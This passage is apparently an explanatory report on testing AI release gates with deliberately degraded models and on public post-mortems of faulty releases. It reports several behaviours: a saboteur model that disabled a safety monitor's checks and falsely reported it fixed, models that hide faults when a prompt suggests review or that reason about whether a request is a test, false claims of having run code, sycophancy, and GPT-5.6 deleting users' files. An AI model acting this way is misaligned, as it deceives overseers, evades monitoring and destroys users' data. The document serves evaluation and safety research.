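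*Earlier checkpoints*, the copies that developers save during training, can provide examples of the same fault at several strengths. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks models through harmful training and asks each checkpoint 72 questions. The paper treats one misaligned answer in 72 (1.4%) as noise and calls a checkpoint dangerous above 6%, which is five or more misaligned answers if all 72 count. A checkpoint with a true rate of 8%, roughly where the paper places the start of noticeable misbehaviour, would give fewer than five misaligned answers about 31% of the time. Developers who want to plot checkpoints on a curve need more than 72 responses from each to place it reliably.

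*Altered instructions* are the method that takes the least effort. The developer uses a hidden message to tell the unmodified model to behave badly, and removes the message afterwards. This is easy to repeat for many faults, but a model that follows an instruction may behave quite differently from one whose training has changed.

Two other methods give finer control over strength. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, average the weights of the original and the degraded model:

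$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{degraded}}$$

Setting $q=0$ gives the original model, and $q=1$ gives the fully degraded one. The unsafe rate may not rise in proportion to $q$, so the developer has to measure it at each setting. Nadaf instead added a pattern to a model's internal activity while it generated text. As the size of the pattern increased, the share of misaligned answers rose to 45.4%. A random pattern of the same size had no such effect.

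A developer can also download a model that is already unsafe. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) audits four safety-trained models and uses Dolphin 2.9, a public version of Llama 3 with its safety training undone, as a *positive control*, a case where the test should find a problem. A suite that passed such a model would be useless, but catching it is weak evidence that the suite would catch a subtle regression.

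### Checking that the fault is there

A model labelled as having a fault may not have it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) screened 13 versions of Qwen 3 14B from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of models with planted behaviours. Only seven showed their planted behaviour clearly enough, compared with the original Qwen model, to meet the paper's preset criteria.

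If a suite killed those seven and missed the other six, its mutation score would be 54% with all 13 counted and 100% with only the seven. Counting all 13 penalizes the suite for missing faults that may barely exist. Counting only the seven repeats Bhadra's mistake of excluding mutants that may have a weak but real fault. It is better to measure how strong each fault is, using prompts written to provoke it, and place the model on the sensitivity curve accordingly.

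A degraded model also needs to be compared with a copy that has had similar but harmless training. Nadaf trained some models on insecure code and others on the same code presented as teaching material, which should do much less damage. None of the original model's 400 answers were misaligned. The rate was 1.8% to 5.2% for the insecure-code models, but 4.5% to 8.0% for the models trained on the teaching version. A suite that flagged the insecure-code models could therefore have been detecting an effect common to both kinds of training.

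Wang and colleagues propose three checks: that the degraded model shows the planted behaviour, keeps its general abilities and otherwise writes like the original. The first check includes removing the intended trigger to see whether the behaviour stops. They examined 80 published models from one collection and found that chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original's level, and a measure of how natural the models' reasoning looked had fallen to 46.7%. In another collection, two models showed the planted behaviour equally often, about 71% of the time, but one got stuck repeating itself in ordinary conversation.

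Such damage can bias a test in either direction. A judge may mark rambling text as unsafe, so the suite gets credit for a fault it didn't detect. Or the model may become too incoherent to give usable dangerous instructions, so the suite appears to miss a fault that the model can no longer express. Nadaf guards against the first error by counting an answer as misaligned only if it scores at least 50 out of 100 for coherence.

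Researchers disagree about how common the damage is. A commenter on the LessWrong post *your model organisms might be fried* considers most of the evidence for such damage weak, but also found that training a reasoning model on answers without reasoning could badly damage its ability to reason.

The baseline and the degraded model should also go through the suite in the same session. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), the rates of harmful behaviour in two sets of runs seemed to differ by 8.3 percentage points. When the researchers measured both sets together, the gap shrank to 0.2 points.

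### When the tester knows the fault

A suite written for one known fault can separate a degraded model from its baseline quite reliably. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that writes and runs test scenarios for whatever behaviour a researcher specifies. They gave Claude models ten different hidden instructions, each producing an odd trait, and ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the unaltered one. The tests separated nine of the ten altered models from the unaltered one. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed about as often, so the altered model was close to an equivalent mutant.

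The result also depended on which model played the user. One trait tested was growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. On this trait, the altered and unaltered models differed by only one point on a ten-point scale when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six points when other models did. A suite with a simulated user can therefore stop detecting a degraded model when the developer changes the simulator, even if the scenarios stay the same.

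These tests are an easy case for a gate because the tool had a description of each fault. A release suite has to catch faults that nobody had described when the suite was written.

Models already known to be good or bad can also be used to check the judge alone. Nadaf did this with an automated judge, using the untouched model as the zero point. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* reports that an earlier judge had overcounted simulated killings by about a factor of two, and by different amounts for different models. An error that varies between models can create a false regression or hide a real one. Passing this check shows that the judge would recognise a bad response, but not that the suite's prompts would elicit one.

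### When the tester has to find the fault

In blind audits, the testers don't know what the fault is. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early exercise in which the company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it. Three teams found the objective.

The experiment most like a release gate tested Anthropic's own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two harmless versions as controls. Petri, an automated tool, tested each of the five with the settings of a real audit and produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who also does this job in real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were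 saboteurs.

He correctly identified all five models. He put the chance that each of the three saboteurs was trying to sabotage the company above 97%, and the chance for each of the two harmless models below 50%. This is encouraging, but detecting three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 44%.

On their own, Petri's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one that had learned the most blatant sabotage. The evidence against the other two was in the individual transcripts, which Petri had nearly always flagged correctly. That evidence disappeared in the averages because all five models, including the harmless ones, also misbehaved in erratic ways unrelated to sabotage. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A release gate based only on average unsafe rates could miss a rare but serious fault in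 the same way, so somebody should read the worst responses even when the average is acceptable.

The choice of control made a large difference. Compared with the public version of Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs had clearly raised scores, and the automated audit would have succeeded unaided. But the two harmless versions also had raised scores. A gate that used the public version as its baseline might have blocked all five, and a developer without the harmless controls would have counted three successful detections without noticing that the training itself had raised the scores.

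### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of targets. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, deferring to users who are wrong and secretly favouring Russia's interests, in Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess, producing 56 models. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

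With plain chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. They also gave it transcripts from Petri's ready-made scenarios, and its success rate fell to 30.9%. The overall figures conceal large differences between behaviours:

| Planted behaviour | Found with plain chat | Found with Petri's transcripts added |
|---|---|---|
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
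| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

The scenarios mostly involve chances to commit high-stakes sabotage, and their designers did not mean them to cover every kind of bad behaviour. Petri's summaries also distracted the agent. After reading them, it questioned the model about a third as often, and half of the time it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, instead of exploring for itself. A developer who adopts a standard set of scenarios unchanged could likewise collect a lot of evidence about the wrong faults.

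How the researchers planted the behaviour affected the agent's success even more than the tools did. They trained some models on documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. With the best tool overall, which got the model to continue many pieces of raw text, the agent found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who planted faults by only one method could therefore greatly overrate or underrate a suite.

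AuditBench requires an agent to identify a model's fault, which is harder than a release gate's task of detecting that a candidate is worse than its baseline. However, the agent can invent new questions as it goes, unlike a fixed suite. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate for sound models.

### Faults that only appear under certain conditions

Kane and colleagues trained five models that misbehave only when the system message suggests that nobody will review the responses. For example, one stops warning users about obvious dangers, and another overlooks flaws in users' reasoning. Each has a control that behaves well whether or not the system message suggests this. The researchers tried ten standard ways of getting a model to reveal hidden behaviour, collecting 100 responses per model for each method. With all ten, the faulty models revealed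 the behaviour at rates indistinguishable from those of the controls.

Running those ten tests more times probably wouldn't help, but a prompt that mentions the lack of review would expose the fault quickly. A developer who didn't think of that condition could use the researchers' method, which is to briefly train the suspect model on blatant examples of the fault while changing only a small share of its weights. A model that already has the fault under some conditions picks it up faster than one that doesn't. For all five faults, the model with the fault showed it more strongly than its control after the researchers trained 5% of the weights.

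The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted. Qwen 3.6, a public model, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but ordinary prompts rarely reveal this. When training changed 5% of the trainable weights, these false claims reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produces. Lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in this model, reached 0%. The method needs a list of faults to look for, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

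### Planted faults in a safety filter

The closest thing to a mutation score for an automatic regression check comes from an experiment on filters rather than language models. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied a filter that screens the text an AI agent reads for hidden malicious instructions. Its early stages decide the clear cases and send borderline ones to a neural classifier. To test whether a benchmark of 25,000 prompts would reveal a broken classifier, they replaced the classifier's verdicts with a constant.

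Setting every verdict to "malicious" changed 12 of the filter's decisions, all for the better, while setting every verdict to "harmless" changed 140, all for the worse. Both differences were statistically significant, so the benchmark detected both mutants, even though the first was better than the original. A release gate therefore has to check the direction of a difference as well as its size.

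The researchers simulated a second system from public classifiers and planted four faults in each of 42 configurations. They compared an ordinary regression check on the filter's decisions, a monitor of the classifier's accuracy, and a gate designed to detect whether the classifier's verdicts affect the output at all.

| Planted fault | Regression check | Classifier monitor | Purpose-built gate |
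|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's ranking reversed | 31 of 42 | 36 of 42 | 31 of 42 |
| Most of the ranking replaced by noise | 32 of 42 | 36 of 42 | 29 of 42 |
| "Harmless" verdicts no longer release anything | 20 of 42 | 0 of 42 | 42 of 42 |
| Classifier's threshold moved | 15 of 42 | 0 of 42 | 8 of 42 |

No check was best for every fault, and an average over the four faults would mostly reflect which ones the researchers had chosen. Many of the regression check's misses came from configurations where nearly all borderline inputs were attacks. A filter that blocks everything borderline makes few mistakes in those configurations, so the fault hardly changes the benchmark result. The same fault could matter a great deal if users began sending more harmless borderline inputs.

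The filter was easier to test than a language model would be, because its decisions are almost perfectly repeatable and every prompt has a known right answer. No published study appears to run a complete, fixed safety suite on a range of degraded language models and report what share of them the suite's release gate blocks.

### Objections to the method

Planted faults may be unlike real ones, or much easier to detect. Treutlein and colleagues point out that their saboteurs made no effort to hide and sometimes acted blatantly, and that subtle underperformance that looks like honest error would be much harder to spot. A developer can partly address this by planting weak faults as well as strong ones, using several methods, and including faults that arise as side effects of ordinary training. Candidates the developer rejected in the past are better still because their faults are real, though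 none of these approaches produces a representative sample of future faults.

Planting a fault can also leave traces that make it easier to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, which may make their models easier to audit than models with naturally acquired faults. This mainly affects tools that inspect the model's internals. A suite that checks only responses is more likely to react to general damage, such as the erratic behaviour in Treutlein and colleagues' models. Bowman found many incriminating transcripts by looking for bizarre behaviour, but a real saboteur might not behave bizarrely. Harmlessly trained controls reveal this problem, and averaging the model's weights with the original model's can reduce it.

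A third objection is that a capable model may detect a test, which an ordinary program can't do. In one transcript, a saboteur considered whether an unauthorised request was a test, then refused it, reasoning in part that good behaviour might earn it more freedom later. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their tests might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of getting away with it.

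When calibrating the suite, however, the developer controls what the degraded model does. It can build a model that behaves well whenever a prompt looks like a test, as Kane and colleagues' models behave well under apparent supervision. If the suite passes that model, the developer learns that its prompts are recognisable enough as tests for a model to hide a fault. This only partly answers the objection, because a future candidate may recognise clues that the degraded model didn't.

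Developers may also fit the suite to the planted faults, as Du and colleagues' test inputs were partly fitted to their mutants. They should set some degraded models aside and use them only to measure the finished suite. Similarly, Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of their models, which covered six of the 14 behaviours.

This check can also be expensive. Running 10,000 responses on each of 20 degraded models means 200,000 responses, ten times as many as one comparison between a baseline and a candidate. That would cost about $6,000 at three cents per run, the price of Bhardwaj's agent tests. Long tasks on a frontier model cost far more, and training the degraded models adds to the total. Models degraded by altering their instructions, however, cost almost nothing to set up. The developer should usually need to repeat the work only when the suite, the judge or the type of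 model changes, not for every release.

Degraded models also need secure handling, because a model that helps with dangerous requests can do harm if it leaks. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, disabled the monitor's checks and reported that the problem was fixed. Such a model should run only in an isolated environment, with simulated tools and access limited to a few people. The developer should also keep its responses out of other models' training data. Developers should use a mild fault instead of a dangerous one when it would test the suite equally well.

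### Why a miss is stronger evidence than a catch

If a suite fails to flag a deliberately degraded model, this proves that the suite has a blind spot, provided that the model really has the fault and the suite was run enough times to make bad luck an unlikely explanation. Kane and colleagues' five models come close to meeting both conditions for the ten tests they tried. The result stands even if the planted fault is artificial, because one missed case of clear hidden sycophancy is enough to disprove the claim that the tests detect it.

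A catch shows only that the suite can detect that fault, at that strength, planted in that way. The developer should still read the responses that led to the catch, in case the judge was reacting to garbled text. Even 20 catches out of 20 are compatible with a detection rate of 84% for faults of the same kinds, and they don't measure the detection rate for kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.

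If the suite still misses the fault after more runs, it needs new prompts. The developer should test those prompts on a different model with the same kind of fault, because success on the original might only show that they fit that model.

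## Released models with faults that the tests missed

Developers' published accounts of faulty releases are evidence about which faults get past release tests in practice, whereas a developer who degrades a model on purpose chooses the fault. The best-known faulty release is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

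The updated model was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI regarded this as a possible safety problem, partly because many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

During training, the model writes responses, several *reward signals* score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably amplified the problem because they can favour agreeable responses.

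Changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and three new signals each score the flattering answer one point higher. If a developer gives one new signal a weight of 0.2 and the main signal 0.8, the honest answer wins by 0.6 points. If all three new signals have a weight of 0.2, the main signal has only 0.4, and the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points.

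OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations (fixed test sets for skills such as mathematics, coding and chat) and safety evaluations. It also had experts talk to the model and ran an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use, with a small number of users. The offline results generally looked good, and the A/B test users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. No release test measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI decided that the positive results from users outweighed the experts' unease.

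The release began on a Thursday and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem from user feedback and internal signals. It changed the model's system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why reruns would not have helped

The cause was a blind spot, so more runs of the same tests would only have repeated the good scores.

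A larger A/B test could have strengthened the case for releasing the faulty model. Suppose 52% of users prefer the new model. With 1,000 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 49% to 55%, so a cautious developer might hesitate. With 100,000, it runs from 51.7% to 52.3%, and the developer can be confident that users prefer the new model, but they may prefer it because of the fault. OpenAI's A/B tests also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had newly rewarded in training, so they were a poor independent check on the effects of that reward.

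Before releasing the update, OpenAI could have tested its offline evaluations on a deliberately degraded model, such as a copy of GPT-4o trained or instructed to agree with users. If the copy had scored well, as the real update did, OpenAI would have known that the evaluations missed sycophancy. It could also have asked paid raters to compare the copy's answers with the original's. If they had preferred the copy's answers, OpenAI would have known not to treat a win in an A/B test as evidence that an update wasn't sycophantic.

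A developer can plant only faults that someone has thought of, but people had already thought of sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. A developer could go through a document like that and plant a violation of each rule.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider an "alpha" phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback. It also committed to blocking launches over testers' impressions even when the A/B results look good. That last change addresses a weakness in the release process, since the expert testers' doubts were the only warning and OpenAI had no rule for how much weight to give them.

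### A fault that no rule mentioned

Some faults are not covered by any written rule. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how models, starting with GPT-5.1 or possibly earlier, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the GPT-5.1 launch, but no test score dropped. OpenAI began investigating verbal habits after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included.

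The cause was a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses. The mentions then spread to responses without the personality, and text containing goblins turned up in the training data for GPT-5.5. That model had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it overused goblins too.

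Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a reward signal could spread a dangerous habit in the same way. A routine comparison of word frequencies between the baseline and the candidate would probably have flagged a 175% rise, even if nobody had thought to look for goblins. It would also flag many intended changes, so a flag is a better reason to investigate a candidate than to block it.

### Faults in the software around the model

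A sound model can give bad responses because of the software that runs it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's responses worse in August and September. The bugs affected quality rather than safety, but similar faults could also affect refusals.

The first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

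Random variation could easily have hidden the bug at its original rate, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted. If a model normally fails 10% of test tasks and a misrouted request fails 35% of the time, that rate would raise overall failures only to 10.2%. Detecting the increase with 90% power would take about 390,000 responses from each version. With 16% of requests misrouted, overall failures would rise to 14%, and about 1,100 responses from each version would be enough.

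Collecting more responses helps only if the test requests take the same route through the servers as users' requests. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. A suite that ran in one long session might miss the bug completely or encounter it on nearly every prompt. Anthropic has said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, partly to catch errors like this one.

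The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic addressed this gap in its tests by adding a simple check for unexpected characters. The third bug came from a shortcut for finding the highest-scoring tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results, only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Rerunning a test at an unaffected batch size would never have exposed it. An older workaround had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

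Anthropic's checks had included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small "canary" groups. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which can hide the damage from a test that scores only the final answer. User reports led to the investigation, but the early ones were hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, which is also the aim of choosing tests by the mutants they kill.

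Users also found the faults described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026. Three changes had made Claude Code worse:

| Change | Result of the checks before release | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Slightly worse answers, much shorter waits | Anthropic accepted the trade-off, but users disliked it |
| Old reasoning deleted once after an hour's idleness; a bug deleted it on every later turn | Passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use | The bug affected only resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
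| An instruction to keep responses short | No regression in several weeks of testing | The evaluations were too narrow, and one in a broader set later showed a 3% drop |

The first fault was a misjudgement, because the tests had measured the decline, but the tests missed the second and third. Anthropic's remedies include having more staff use the exact version that customers get, and running a broad suite of tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions.

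Anthropic also used the second fault to check its automated code reviewer. Given all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. One bug is not enough to rank the two models as reviewers, but testing a safeguard on a real past fault takes little effort.

A rise in user complaints is a reason to run more tests, but it doesn't establish that the model has regressed. After complaints that OpenAI's Codex had got worse, engineers spent a week looking for the cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found no single large fault but several small ones, including slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug, affecting under 0.25% of sessions, that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. People were also using more complicated set-ups than before.

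### A regression that OpenAI measured before release

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether an agent can do its work without overwriting a user's changes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 and the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83. If these scores are the share of tasks without an overwrite, failures rose from 12% to 17%. In other tests, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not requested. OpenAI described the absolute rates of such behaviour as low and released the model.

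The system card is dated 9 July 2026, and the AI Incident Database dates its entry on lost files to 10 July. One developer reported that the model had cleared a live production database, and an investor said it had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said the deletions most often happened when the user had given Codex full access to the computer without protections, and the model deleted the user's home folder by mistake while trying to set up a temporary one.

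These deletions may be unrelated to the lower test score, since deleting a home folder is a different error from overwriting someone's edits. Sottiaux also described only a handful of reports, too few to estimate a rate. Still, a higher rate of overwriting is a good reason to test for other kinds of data loss before release, especially with full access switched on.

### Which faults become public

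We can't determine from published accounts how often release gates miss regressions. Suppose ten of a developer's candidate models have regressions and the gate catches six. Users notice one of the other four, and the developer publishes an account of it. An outsider learns of one missed regression, just as they would if the gate had caught nine of the ten.

Users also notice some kinds of fault much more readily than others. People complain about stray Thai characters and missing files. If a model became slightly more willing to explain how to make a poison, the person who asked would have no reason to complain. This may be why so many published cases concern quality rather than misuse, and it makes them a poor guide to how common each kind of fault is.

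These accounts come from the developers themselves, and some of their explanations are better supported than others. Anthropic traced its compiler bug to a particular operation and reproduced it in a short program, but never reproduced it on Sonnet 4. OpenAI's explanation of the sycophancy was an early assessment, and confirming it would require retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time.

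Even one account proves that a kind of fault can pass a real release gate. The withdrawn model can then be used to check new tests, as a degraded model with a real fault. For example, OpenAI could run its new sycophancy tests on the April 2025 version of GPT-4o and on the version it restored. If a test doesn't score the two differently, it needs more work.

### Tests drawn from real conversations

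A developer can look for faults that its other tests miss by replaying recent user conversations through the candidate model before release, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulations. Users wrote the prompts, so the test doesn't depend on the developer's guesses about what they will ask.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares forecasts from simulated deployment with what happened after release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the production results. Across several releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. In 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least that factor, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times. Tests using OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave, predicted the direction correctly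 only seven times, about as often as random guessing would.

Tests built from past failures concentrate on the old model's weak spots, so a candidate model can improve on them while getting worse elsewhere. They can also make an unchanged model appear to improve. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of replying unsafely to each of 1,000 prompts, and the developer saves the roughly 200 prompts on which it fails. The same model will fail on only about 40 of them when it is rerun. The developer therefore has to rerun the old model on the saved prompts and compare the candidate with those results, not with the original failures.

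For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast rates no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

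Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 of these conversations, then used a judge to look for 19 kinds of bad behaviour. For the three newest models, the rates of bad behaviour were on average within about a factor of three of the production rates.

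The estimates are accurate enough to separate common faults from rare ones, because the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, but they are too coarse to use as a release threshold. A rise from 0.8% to 1.2% is only a factor of 1.5, and some of the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten. Comparing two models on the same conversations should cancel some of the error, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that comparisons on WildChat conversations picked the better of two models only 63.9% of the time. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for faults linked to agents than for other faults. Most of the WildChat conversations were short chats, with little of the tool use that agent faults depend on.

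For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared one simulation with another so that errors common to both would cancel out. From this comparison, it forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, which it judged acceptable because the rate remained low. It used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories. That is reasonable for deciding what to investigate, but it would flag up to one in ten of the categories that had not changed.

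Replayed conversations might well have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, since many people ask for advice on personal decisions, but only if the judge counted excessive agreement as a fault. Sheahan and Carroll's 19 categories include emotional reliance, but none is called sycophancy.

### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in stages, first to staff, then to a small group of customers, and then to everyone. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 beginning on 26 June 2026, with general release planned for the following weeks. A staged release can expose faults that the test suite missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited staff use of one model revealed failures that the company's evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access, built new tests from those failures and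 then restored limited access.

Releasing a model in stages limits how many people encounter a fault, but some must encounter it before anyone can report it. Suppose a product handles a million conversations a day and a fault affects 1% of them. Suppose also that one affected user in a hundred reports the fault, and that the developer needs 20 reports to recognise the problem and two more days to withdraw the model.

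| Released to | Time until 20 reports | Conversations affected before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5 hours | 22,000 |
| 1% of users | 20 days | 2,200 |

The small release reduces the rate of harm by nine tenths, but it takes almost three weeks to reveal the fault. In both cases, about 2,000 conversations go wrong before the developer knows about the fault. Better monitoring reduces that number because the developer doesn't have to wait for users to complain. A short trial with a small group may end before enough reports arrive, and a canary release didn't stop any of Anthropic's three bugs in 2025.

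Releasing in stages also protects users only from faults that somebody measures or users dislike. The A/B test of GPT-4o was a small release to real users, and its results favoured the faulty model. OpenAI has since described a monitor that searches past conversations for users who become more upset or discouraged, then checks whether ChatGPT contributed. It can find faults that nobody has named or reported. It might have caught GPT-4o fuelling people's anger, but it would probably have missed the model's warm praise for bad ideas, because users who have just been praised have no reason to sound upset.
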